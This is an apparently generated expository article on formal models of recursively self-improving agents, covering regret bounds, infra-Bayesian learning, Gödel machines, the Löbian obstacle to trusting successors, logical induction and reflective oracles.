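# Recursive self-improvement in formal models of rational agents with quasi-Bayesian learning

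## Self-modifying agents and the standards they are judged by

Recursive self-improvement is improvement in which each gain also makes an agent better at finding further gains. The usual picture is of a computer program that redesigns itself, uses its new abilities to redesign itself again, and so on. This raises the mathematical question of how a learning agent can change its own program, or build another agent to take over its work, and still count as rational by its own standards. Most work in decision theory does not address this question, because it takes the agent's way of deciding as given and studies only what it recommends.

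Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has developed one approach with Alex Appel and other collaborators. Her agents learn partial properties of the world and choose the policy with the best worst-case guarantee given those properties. She first called these agents quasi-Bayesian and later infra-Bayesian. Much of the work appeared in forum posts and comments that mix proved theorems with definitions, sketches and conjectures, so it is important to note which claims have been proved.

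### Policies, environments and regret

The basic model comes from reinforcement learning, the part of learning theory that studies agents who act and observe the results. In each round, the agent picks an action from a finite set, and the environment then returns an observation from another finite set. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. A policy assigns to each history a probability distribution over the agent's next action. An environment assigns to each history that ends in an action a probability distribution over the next observation.

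Each round n also brings a reward rₙ between 0 and 1, which depends on the history. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expected utility of a policy π in an environment μ is then

EU(π, μ) = E[(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)]

where E averages over the chance in both the policy and the environment, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0.99 cares mostly about the next hundred rounds or so. As γ approaches 1, its horizon grows without limit.

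The agent does not know which environment it faces. It has a hypothesis class, which is a set of candidate environments, and a prior, which gives each candidate a weight. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility on average over the class, each environment counting by its weight. Regret compares a policy with what someone who knew the environment could have achieved:

Rg(π, μ) = [the highest EU(π′, μ) of any policy π′] − EU(π, μ)

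A hypothesis class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret tends to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. In other words, in any environment of the class, an agent with a long enough horizon can do almost as well as one that knew the environment from the start.

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two arms. Suppose the left arm always pays 0.5, and the right arm always pays 0.9 in environment G and 0.1 in environment B. An agent that always pulls the left arm has no regret in B, but its regret in G is 0.4, however close the discount factor γ is to 1. Another agent pulls the right arm once, then keeps pulling it if it paid 0.9 and otherwise switches to the left arm for good. This agent has no regret in G. In B it loses 0.4 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so its regret is 0.4 × (1 − γ), which is 0.04 at γ = 0.9 and 0.004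 at γ = 0.99. In both environments, its regret tends to 0 as γ tends to 1, so the class {G, B} is learnable.

The agent's choice also depends on the prior probability p it gives G. One pull of the right arm is worth the risk if p is greater than (1 − γ)(1 − p). At γ = 0.99, this threshold is just under one per cent, so a Bayes-optimal agent that gives G one chance in 200 will never pull the right arm, and if G is true it forgoes 0.4 for ever. At γ = 0.999, the same agent tries the arm. Only a prior that gives G zero probability keeps the agent away from the arm at every γ.

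The general theorem behind the example is that the Bayes-optimal policies learn any countable and learnable class if the prior gives every member some weight. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an exposition of the theory, gives this result and a proof that bandits are learnable even when the arms' rewards are random. In that proof, the agent mostly plays the arm with the best average reward so far and tries the others less and less often, and the averages converge to the expected rewards by the law of large numbers. The class of finite environments with hidden states is also learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other.

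Some classes of environments are not learnable. If one button leads to permanent reward and another to permanent misery, and the class includes both ways of wiring them, no policy has low regret in both environments. Pressing the wrong button is a trap, an action whose harm cannot be undone. Learnability also puts no limit on how long learning takes. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a terminal that gives reward only after the agent enters an n-bit password. The agent can always start again, so there is no trap, but the time it needs to find the password grows exponentially with n.

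### Learning, rewriting and building a successor

People use "self-improvement" for at least three things: an agent learning over time, making a significant improvement to itself, or building a powerful tool. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, lists all three and treats them as cases of one problem, handing one's goals to something more capable. Keeping them separate helps with the mathematics.

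The bandit agent learns without changing its program. It gets more reward in its second round in B than in its first because the program is a function from histories to actions, and the history is longer by the second round. This kind of improvement fits the model above, and regret measures how good it is.

A self-modifying agent takes an action that changes the program that chooses its later actions. Suppose program P runs for a hundred rounds and then overwrites itself with program Q. To anyone who sees only actions and observations, P and Q together amount to a single policy that follows P on short histories and Q on long ones. That policy has one expected utility and one regret. So within the standard model, self-modification achieves nothing that a more elaborate fixed program could not have achieved from the beginning.

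The model leaves out two things that give an agent reason to rewrite itself. The first is the computation a program needs, since Q may reach the same answers as P in a thousandth of the time. The second is that a real program runs on a physical machine, where other parts of the world can read, copy or damage it. *Embedded Agency* calls agents that lack this second feature "dualistic", and its example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI's prior covers all computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses includes anything like itself.

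An agent can also build a successor as a separate machine and keep running alongside it. There are then two policies, and the first agent has to predict the second, which may be much more intelligent. An agent that rewrites its own program faces the same difficulty. Here, "successor" means either the program that acts after a self-modification or a separate agent built to pursue the same goals.

The boundary between learning and rewriting is less firm than these definitions suggest. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an agent that runs programs of its choice on an attached computer and learns from their outputs, and calls this a form of self-improvement. The agent's own code stays fixed, but what it learns about computation can "arguably" make it a better learner. Kosoy's hedge is appropriate, since no theorem supported the argument in 2023.

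### Three meanings of "rational by its own lights"

One possible standard, the proof test, counts handing control to a successor as rational if the agent can prove, in the formal system it reasons with, that the successor will serve the agent's goals at least as well as the agent itself would have. Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, makes this test very hard to meet when the successor also acts on proofs.

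Another possible standard, called here the replacement test, is whether an agent free to choose any decision rule for its future self would choose the one it already has. The game of counterfactual mugging shows how an agent can fail this test. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $499,950 on average. After heads, paying looks like a loss of $100, so a conventional agent refuses. Kosoy said in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that such agents would commit in advance to paying if they could, but their decision rule gives them no way to do so. They would switch to a different rule if offered the chance.

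Kosoy prefers the regret test, which requires the agent's rule to satisfy a regret bound for some broad class of environments. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives several reasons for this. On Kosoy's account, saying that an agent has learned a fact means that it behaves optimally given that fact, which is exactly what a regret bound states. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many imagined worlds, but this does not guarantee that it does well in the actual one. She also points out that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they can design rockets, which hints at some guarantee that holds well beyond the original environment. This last reason is suggestive at most, since many things other than a regret bound could explain that ability.

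In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claimed that any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm has Bayesian regret (regret averaged over a prior) that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior, including deep-learning algorithms whose prior nobody can yet describe. This is a conjecture, and its strength depends heavily on which priors count as "natural". In an environment where every action yields the same reward, no policy has any regret, so every algorithm would meet this standard under a prior concentrated on such environments.

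The two-armed bandit shows that these tests can give different results. A program that always pulls the left arm can easily prove that an exact copy of itself will do no worse, so the handover passes the proof test, but the regret in G remains 0.4. An agent whose prior gives G no weight also always pulls the left arm. It passes the replacement test because, by its own beliefs, no other rule earns more, but it fails the regret test. An agent that pulls the right arm ten times before it draws any conclusion has a regret in B of 0.4 × (1 − γ¹⁰), which tends to zero as γ approaches 1, so it learns the class. Yet at γ = 0.99 that regret is about 0.038, against 0.004 for the agent that pulls once. Switching to the faster rule would be an improvement, but the asymptotic regret test does not distinguish between the two. None of these agents needs to prove anything in order to act, which is why learning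 theory can largely leave formal proof aside.

### What the guarantees assume

All the guarantees above assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses in the agent's prior. Nearly all of reinforcement learning theory rests on this assumption, because one shows that a class is learnable by checking the regret only in the environments it contains. Bayesian prediction depends on it too. The merging-of-opinions theorem ensures that the agent's forecasts converge to what actually happens if the truth is in the prior. Kosoy told AXRP that there is in general no guarantee otherwise. One can recover some guarantees by assuming that the world settles into a stable statistical pattern, but she thinks that assumption is far too strong for the real world.

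*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows with a small construction that an agent can learn a broad class of environments and still behave badly outside it. The agent has two actions, one of which is always worse whatever it observes, and the class contains only bandits. One possible policy plays the worse action as long as the observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the better action after the first break. If the observations come from a fair coin, the pattern survives each further round with probability one half. With a difference of 1 between the two actions, the expected regret is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2), or about 0.02 at γ = 0.99, so the policy is excellent by the standards of its class. But in an environment where the observations always alternate, it plays the worse action forever.

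With a broader class of hypotheses, the same problem arises for other sequences. A class that includes every finite-state environment of the well-behaved kind described earlier can account for alternation, but a policy can still fail on a sequence that marks the square-free numbers, which no finite-state environment is likely to produce. The real world may likewise contain a natural regularity to which every hypothesis in the class assigns a probability close to zero.

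Bayes-optimality helps a little, but not enough. In another example from the same exposition, the observations spell out a message in Morse code promising the agent a long reward if it keeps playing the worse action until some later round. The reward doesn't come, and a new message contains an apology and another promise. For certain priors, the Bayes-optimal policy keeps following these messages for a substantial part of its effective lifetime, even though the class is learnable and contains no traps. Such a prior has to be rather contrived, but it is still legitimate, and the theorem about Bayes-optimal policies does not rule out this behaviour.

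For an agent that thinks about its own program, the realizability assumption fails almost by construction. The agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so they must be simpler to compute than the agent itself, and its hypothesis class therefore can't include the agent. Whether something is realizable thus depends on the learner. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, imagines a learning algorithm with enough computing power that a human mind is realizable for it, while the world as a whole is far from realizable. Learning theorists have a well-developed account of unrealizable problems in classification and online prediction, but according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, they understand much less about such problems in reinforcement learning.

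### From incomplete models to infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's response is to let a hypothesis describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. In 2018 she called such hypotheses incomplete models, each a convex set of environments. She extended these to fuzzy models and fuzzy beliefs, in which an environment can belong to the set to a greater or lesser degree. She adopted the term "quasi-Bayesian" in 2019, and from 2020 her posts with Appel used "infra-Bayesian" instead. As she explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), imprecise probability theory already had credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions, and the agent maximises its expected utility as if an adversary picked the distribution. She and Appel added the link to reinforcement learning and a more general kind of belief. They needed the latter because updating each distribution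 in a set separately can lead an agent to abandon its own earlier plan. Kosoy also renamed her design for an agent with an attached computer from Turing reinforcement learning to metacognitive agents, because she had come to think that "reinforcement learning" implies a world without traps.

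## Approving a successor by proof

An agent that follows the proof test changes its program only after proving that the change serves its goals. This test is attractive because a proof, unlike a trial run, also covers situations the agent has never met. Schmidhuber (2003) worked out a detailed design for such an agent in *Gödel Machines*.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs in a formal system A. The axioms of A describe the hardware, the machine's complete initial code, the utility function and whatever the designer assumes about the environment. This initial code includes the proof searcher, which is possible because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

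The searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch to the new code at time t) > u(keep the old code at time t)

Here u is the machine's expected reward over the rest of its lifetime, accounting for the resources its own computation uses. Once the searcher finds a proof, the machine checks that time t has not yet passed, then transfers control to the new code. The new code may overwrite any software on the machine, including the searcher.

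Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem implies that the machine will not settle for the first small gain it finds. Keeping the old code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher would find later. The theorem assumes that A is consistent, meaning that A does not prove a contradiction. The optimality is also relative to the axioms and the initial searcher, so it is narrower than the name suggests. The machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments it will never prove a target theorem.

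Some rewrites are easy to prove worthwhile. Suppose that pressing a lever repeatedly earns the highest possible reward, and that the initial program is running a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and press the lever. It may even delete its proof searcher, since nothing the searcher could find would earn more.

Harder cases are limited by how long the search takes. The searcher tries small proof-generating programs and gives each a share of the time in proportion to its prior probability. If a program with probability P would produce the proof in f steps, the search takes on the order of f/P steps. Schmidhuber proves that this is the best possible order of growth, because 1/P does not depend on the size of the problem. But 1/P can be enormous. For a program of 20 instructions, each drawn from a list of 10, P is 10⁻²⁰, so a proof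 that takes a thousand steps to write takes about 10²³ steps to find. The machine may rewrite its searcher to reduce this factor, but only after the original, slow searcher has found a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

In the lever example, the new program does no reasoning that the old one would have to assess. Usually, though, a self-improving agent's new program will go on making decisions that the old one cannot foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this situation in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent design "tiles" if an agent of that design will approve a successor of the same design, which will approve another, and so on, like a pattern of tiles repeating across a floor. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes this from a harder problem, in which the successor has to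 be more intelligent than the agent that builds it.

If an agent could work out everything its successor would do, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and reasoning that respects it is called Vingean reflection. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that the principle rules out backwards induction, in which an agent works out what the later player will do in each case and then plans around it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which presents a paper by Soares and Fallenstein, adds that the usual framework of expected utility maximisation does not respect the principle either.

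People manage this kind of reasoning in practice. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they could conclude that it would play to win. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses this example and gives the corresponding rule that, in formal models, a successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers. The parent may prove that every action the successor takes will meet some criterion, as long as the proof does not rely on knowing which action that will be.

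### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Suppose the parent reasons in a formal system T, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The parent takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to a goal G. It is considering whether to build a successor that also uses T and follows the same rule.

Write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". T can express this statement because proofs are finite strings of symbols, and one can code them as numbers. The parent's argument for building the successor would be:

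1. If the successor takes an action b, then T proves that b leads to G.
2. If T proves that b leads to G, then b does lead to G.
3. So if the successor takes b, G will come about.

The parent also has to show separately that the successor will act at all. Step 1 follows from the successor's source code. Step 2 is harder because the parent does not know which b the successor will choose, so it cannot check the proof. It has to accept □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") for every φ of the form "b leads to G".

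Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, severely restricts when T can prove this. If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses three properties of provability. Whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable. From □(φ → ψ) and □φ, T can infer □ψ. And from □φ, T can infer □□φ. The proof also uses a self-referential sentence L, which T proves equivalent to "□L → φ", or "if T proves L, then φ". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

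1. Since L is equivalent to □L → φ, T proves that □L implies □(□L → φ).
2. T also proves that □L implies □□L. Together with line 1, this means that □L implies □φ.
3. By assumption, □φ implies φ. So T proves □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L. It follows that T proves □L.
5. From lines 3 and 4, T proves φ.

The parent can therefore prove step 2 of its argument for an action b only if T already proves that b leads to G. But it needs step 2 for every action the successor might take. If T proved step 2 for all of them, it would also prove that they all lead to G, and anything would pass the parent's test. If T proved that every sentence it proves is true, Löb's theorem with φ as "0 = 1" would imply that T proves 0 = 1. So a consistent T cannot prove that everything it proves is true, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

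The parent cannot prove in T that the successor's actions will lead to G, so by its own rule it has to refuse, even when the successor is an exact copy of itself. This obstacle does not show that the successor is dangerous, since a mathematician who believes that everything T proves is true can see that the successor's actions will lead to G.

Schmidhuber's theorem does not remove the difficulty. He argues that a proof of a target theorem covers all the later rewrites that the new code will make, so that all levels of self-improvement collapse into one. This is correct once the machine has the proof. But if the new code will keep searching for proofs in A and acting on them, the machine can show in general that the later rewrites will be good only by proving that the target theorems A proves are true, and Löb's theorem applies here. Schmidhuber assumes from outside the machine that A is consistent,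 and if it is, the machine cannot prove it. Some rewrites avoid the problem. For example, if the machine deletes its searcher and presses the lever, it will not act on any later proofs.

### Successors with weaker systems

The argument works if the successor uses a weaker system than its parent. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be PA with an added axiom for each sentence φ: if PA proves φ, then φ. A parent that uses T₁ has step 2 as an axiom, so it can approve a successor that uses T₀. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the added axioms are about proofs in T₀, not proofs in T₁. In the same way, T₂ adds the axiom "if T₁ proves φ, then φ" for each φ, T₃ does the same for T₂, and so on.

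But each handover uses up one level. A parent with T₃ can approve a successor with T₂, which can approve one with T₁, which can approve one with T₀. That last agent can approve only agents whose mathematics is weaker than PA. Starting with T₁₀₀ allows a hundred handovers instead of three, but the designer still has to fix a limit in advance. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, whereas in recursive self-improvement a better successor should be able to prove at least as much.

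### Repairs within logic

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to slow the decline in deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to their draft, describes both as infinite sequences of agents. Each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level set at the start.

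Strength can nevertheless decrease for ever without reaching a minimum. Let ZF be a standard system of axioms for set theory. Let Tₙ consist of PA and the following axioms: if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Assuming that ZF is consistent, an agent can prove the condition in PA for any particular n by checking the numbers up to n one at a time. An agent that uses Tₙ can then trust a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁, and every system in the sequence contains all of PA. However, each agent's trust depends on a fact about set theory that has nothing to do with its successor. An agent can also check the condition only for one n at a time, because proving it for every n would require proving that ZF is consistent.

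*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposes a different repair, in which the second agent may think but not act. The first agent then has to judge only whether the second has correctly concluded that some action is permitted, which is easier than giving it general permission to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite, so that it can improve its thinking but not change all of its code.

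One can also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle affects most of the standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which much of game theory and computer science relies. These logics have the three properties that Löb's theorem uses, so they become inconsistent once they also allow self-referential sentences. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this and are meant to stay close to human knowledge and belief. Any such replacement has to give up self-referential sentences, at least one of the three properties, or the principle that the agent's knowledge or beliefs are true or at least consistent.

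Limiting the agent to short proofs is not enough by itself, because Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs in 2016. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that no agent can fully certify its successor and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that self-modifying programs should have to attach a proof to every modification, so that one can still establish properties of the whole system. This use of proof is more modest and probably more practical, because an agent can prove that a change preserves a particular property without vouching for everything it will ever prove. But such a proof covers only the properties someone has thought to specify.

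### Probabilities in place of proofs

Another way out is to let the agent be nearly certain of its successor's reasoning. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a system that assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P. The system obeys a reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The system is certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not necessarily of their exact values. A self-referential sentence shows why the margin matters. Let L be the sentence "P(L) < ½". If P(L) were 0.3, the system would be certain that P(L) is below ½, and therefore certain of L, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were 0.7, the system would be certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0. The only possible value is exactly ½, where the system cannot settle whether P(L) is slightly below ½. This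 small uncertainty keeps the system consistent. A more serious problem is that the system is not computationally feasible.

Soares and Fallenstein write that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. These claims are compatible. The derivation above fails without Löb's theorem, but the sentence L shows that self-reference still limits what a probabilistic reasoner can know about itself.

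Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016. A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as it computes for longer. It only has to keep betting strategies that are reasonably easy to compute from exploiting it without limit, whereas an ordinary Bayesian reasoner has to avoid every set of bets that is certain to lose it money, which requires knowing all the logical consequences of its beliefs. One result is a self-trust property. Roughly, on the supposition that its later self will give a sentence a probability above 0.9, the inductor already gives the sentence a probability of at least about 0.9. This fits the Vingean principle well because the inductor does not need to know how its later self will reach that conclusion.

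However, self-trust holds only in the limit, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Self-trust also applies to beliefs, not actions, and the later self is the same algorithm after more computation, not a new design. Demski and colleagues report that an attempt to build a decision rule on logical induction produced an unsatisfactory rule and no tiling theorem.

### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

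*Understanding Trust* contains tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, although Demski and colleagues present them as mathematical sketches. The agents follow updateless decision theory, a rule that selects the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it made its observations. The simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If the utility of a policy depends only on outward behaviour, every self-modifying policy has the same value as some fixed policy that behaves identically, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The argument is sound but does little to explain trust, because an agent that has already chosen all its later actions leaves no decisions to a successor.

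A second version of the rule chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and on the second it cannot remember the first. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent believes that it presses red on the other occasion with probability q, pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars, so it presses red whenever q is above ⅔. Such an agent would gain from rewriting itself to always press green. Demski and colleagues can prove that this version tiles if they assume that such problems don't arise, but they find the result unsatisfying because the proof relies almost entirely on that assumption.

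Their third theorem is closer to Vingean reflection. The agent knows that it will use its own decision rule to make its later choice, but it need not know which action it will choose. Under several further assumptions, it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. One of these, which Demski and colleagues consider rather strong, is that the agent values "whatever my rule will choose" at least as highly as the best specific choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

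The theorem also covers only modifications that change the agent's response to a single observation and do not lead to further modifications, which excludes recursive self-improvement. Demski and colleagues expect to be able to relax this restriction, but not to remove it for agents that learn. A permanent change has endless consequences, so at any finite time the agent has seen only some of them.

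### What a proof leaves out

Even if the Löbian obstacle had a complete solution, a proof would be only as good as its axioms. In reply to the objection that the real world is uncertain, Schmidhuber points out that the axioms can include probability theory, so that the machine proves theorems about expected reward. But the axioms must then also include a prior over environments, so the proof still depends on the realizability assumption. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concludes that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

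If the axioms for the two-armed bandit in the previous section state that the right arm pays 0.1, the agent can immediately prove that it should always pull the left arm, even if the right arm in fact pays 0.9. A Gödel machine that did try the right arm would be worse off, because it records its observations as theorems. It would have a theorem stating that the arm paid 0.9 and an axiom stating that it pays 0.1, and from that contradiction it could prove anything, including a target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that predictions with a probability below 1 avoid this kind of contradiction. But an agent that makes such predictions is already learning from evidence, and how well it learns depends on its prior, not on its ability to prove theorems.

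The proofs also concern the utility function as written. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which uses computability theory to study limits on self-improvement, includes a result in which an agent's true score falls because its proxy differs from the real objective, even though the agent never modifies its goals.

The Gödel machine's utility function accounts for the computing resources it uses, but the machine must still spend resources on finding a proof before it can benefit from a rewrite. As a shortcut, Schmidhuber lets the machine accept the result of a computation it has run as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find its output. Kosoy's agents with an attached computer rely on this shortcut instead of formal proofs.

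One can also define a good self-improver without mentioning proofs. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers measure an agent's regret in each environment against the best agent in a given family. A "Gödel agent" is one whose largest regret across all the environments is as small as possible. The environment keeps running while the agent computes, so an agent that reaches the same action sooner can get a better score. In a preliminary simulation with 500 small random environments, the smallest achievable worst-case regret fell as the agents had more internal states, but each added state reduced it by less. For finite families, a Gödel agent always exists, but the definition gives no method for constructing one. To approach this standard by learning, an agent must form beliefs about an environment that may contain its own successor, which it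 cannot simulate in full.

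## Why a Bayesian learner cannot fully model itself

A Bayesian agent learns by shifting weight towards the hypotheses that predict its observations well. If the agent will build a successor, its future observations depend on what the successor does, so some hypothesis in its prior should describe the successor. Kosoy argued on the AXRP podcast that an agent cannot have a perfect model even of itself, because it can contradict by its actions any prediction of its behaviour that it reads, and because it is more complex than each of the hypotheses it computes with.

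### An agent told its own next bit

Suppose an agent reads a prediction of the single bit it will output, then outputs the opposite, so the prediction is always wrong. Predicting a probability instead does not help. Let p be the predicted probability that the bit will be 1, and let the agent output 0 if p is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. As with the self-referential sentence L in the previous section, a high p makes the correct probability 0 and a low p makes it 1. Here p = ½ fails too, because the agent then outputs 0, so every p is wrong by at least ½.

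The example rules out only correct predictions that the agent sees before it acts. A prediction hidden from the agent until then could still be right, because the agent's program is deterministic. But a Bayesian agent computes its own hypotheses' predictions before it acts, because it uses them to choose its action.

Most agents have no reason to defy predictions. An agent that outputs whatever bit it reads makes both predictions correct. If an agent reads p, the predicted probability that it outputs 1, and then outputs 1 with probability 1 − p, the only correct prediction is p = ½. A correct prediction exists only if some p stays correct after the agent has responded to it. For the contrary agent, no p does, because its behaviour jumps from one bit to the other at ½. Agents that maximise expected utility also jump, because they switch actions as soon as the alternative looks better.

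Kosoy also concluded that if something in the environment predicts the agent, the agent cannot in general predict it. A successor that holds a copy of its parent's program could be such a predictor. If the parent and successor simulate each other, neither simulation ever finishes.

### An agent larger than its hypotheses

The complexity argument applies even to an agent that never defies a prediction. Suppose the agent's hypotheses are all the programs of 20 bits, and it runs each for up to 1,000 steps. There are about a million such programs, so running them all takes about a billion steps. A hypothesis that simulated the agent would have to fit those billion steps into 1,000. If each hypothesis gets a billion steps instead, the agent needs about 10¹⁵. In general, with programs of l bits and t steps each, the agent needs about 2ˡ × t steps.

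This excludes step-by-step simulation, but a hypothesis might still predict the agent by a shortcut. An agent that always pulls the left arm is easy to predict, however long it deliberates. No such shortcut exists for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, so none of its hypotheses includes a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) explains that a program can approximate each of AIXI's hypotheses from below, but no program can do this for AIXI's own behaviour. A bounded agent's prior likewise leaves out a successor that computes more than the agent does, unless the successor's behaviour is simple.

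### The guarantees that lapse

Let μ be the true environment, w(μ) its prior weight, and ξ the agent's overall forecast, which averages its hypotheses by weight. If w(μ) is positive, then ξ gives every sequence of observations at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. By the merging-of-opinions theorem, this inequality implies that the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. It also bounds the agent's total prediction error by a quantity proportional to ln(1/w(μ)), so lowering the weight from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the bound. If w(μ) = 0, the bound is infinite, and the inequality no longer supplies the premise of the merging theorem. The theorem that Bayes-optimal policies learn any learnable class also doesn't apply, because it covers only environments in the class.

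The merging theorem applies whenever ξ gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true environment μ. Some environments that are not among the hypotheses meet this condition, but an agent whose world contains its own successor has no general assurance that its environment does. Kosoy describes a Bayesian agent as dogmatically certain that the world has low computational complexity, because all its hypotheses have low complexity, and no observation can change this belief because the agent holds it with probability one.

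### Adding the missing hypothesis

Adding the agent's own policy to the hypothesis class with a small weight may not fix the problem, because the agent computes its policy from the class. The addition can change the policy, and the new policy may also be missing from the class. Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop for two agents that model each other. Escaping it requires a class that already contains the optimal policies of agents that use that class as their prior.

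Game theorists know this as the grain of truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game indefinitely and act optimally on their beliefs. In 1993, they proved that if each player's prior gives some weight to the others' actual strategies (the "grain of truth"), their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

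For a long time, only very small classes were known to have this property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of such a class for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. For each round t, the class contains the policy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Against an opponent from this class, the best plan is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect forever. That plan is in the class, whatever the prior. Adding the policy "copy the opponent's last move" destroys the property, because the best response to the larger class is no longer in it.

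### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem for a far larger class, with a device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary source of answers that a program can query, including answers that no program could compute. A reflective oracle O answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may toss coins and may also query O. It follows three rules:

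1. If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers yes.
2. If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, O answers no.
3. In all other cases, O may give either answer or choose at random.

Now let T be the contrary program, which queries O about itself at p = ½ and outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If O answers by tossing a fair coin, T outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the answer breaks no rule. A fixed answer would break one, because if O always answered yes, T would always output 0 and rule 2 would require a no, while if O always answered no, T would always output 1 and rule 1 would require a yes. Randomising at the point where T's behaviour jumps therefore provides the stable prediction that was missing in the earlier example.

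Let M be the class of all environments that a program with access to O can compute. Leike and colleagues prove that the Bayesian mixture over M is itself in M. They also prove that every environment in M has an optimal policy that a program with access to O can compute. To choose between actions a and b with values V(a) and V(b), the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2

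and asks O whether this probability exceeds ½. If the values are 0.9 and 0.5, the probability is 0.7, O answers yes, and the agent takes a. If the values are equal, O may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are then optimal.

M therefore includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents with priors over M. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states the same result and describes the other agents as "of equal power". The merging theorem applies again, so such an agent can learn to predict an exact copy of itself, whereas the Löbian obstacle prevents a proof-based agent from approving such a copy.

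No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell how close they are at any point. Their program searches a tree of partial oracles. At level k it assigns answers to the first k queries with precision 2⁻ᵏ, checks them by running the programs in those queries for k steps, and backtracks if no extension passes the check. Each level has finitely many options, so the program eventually settles on a branch.

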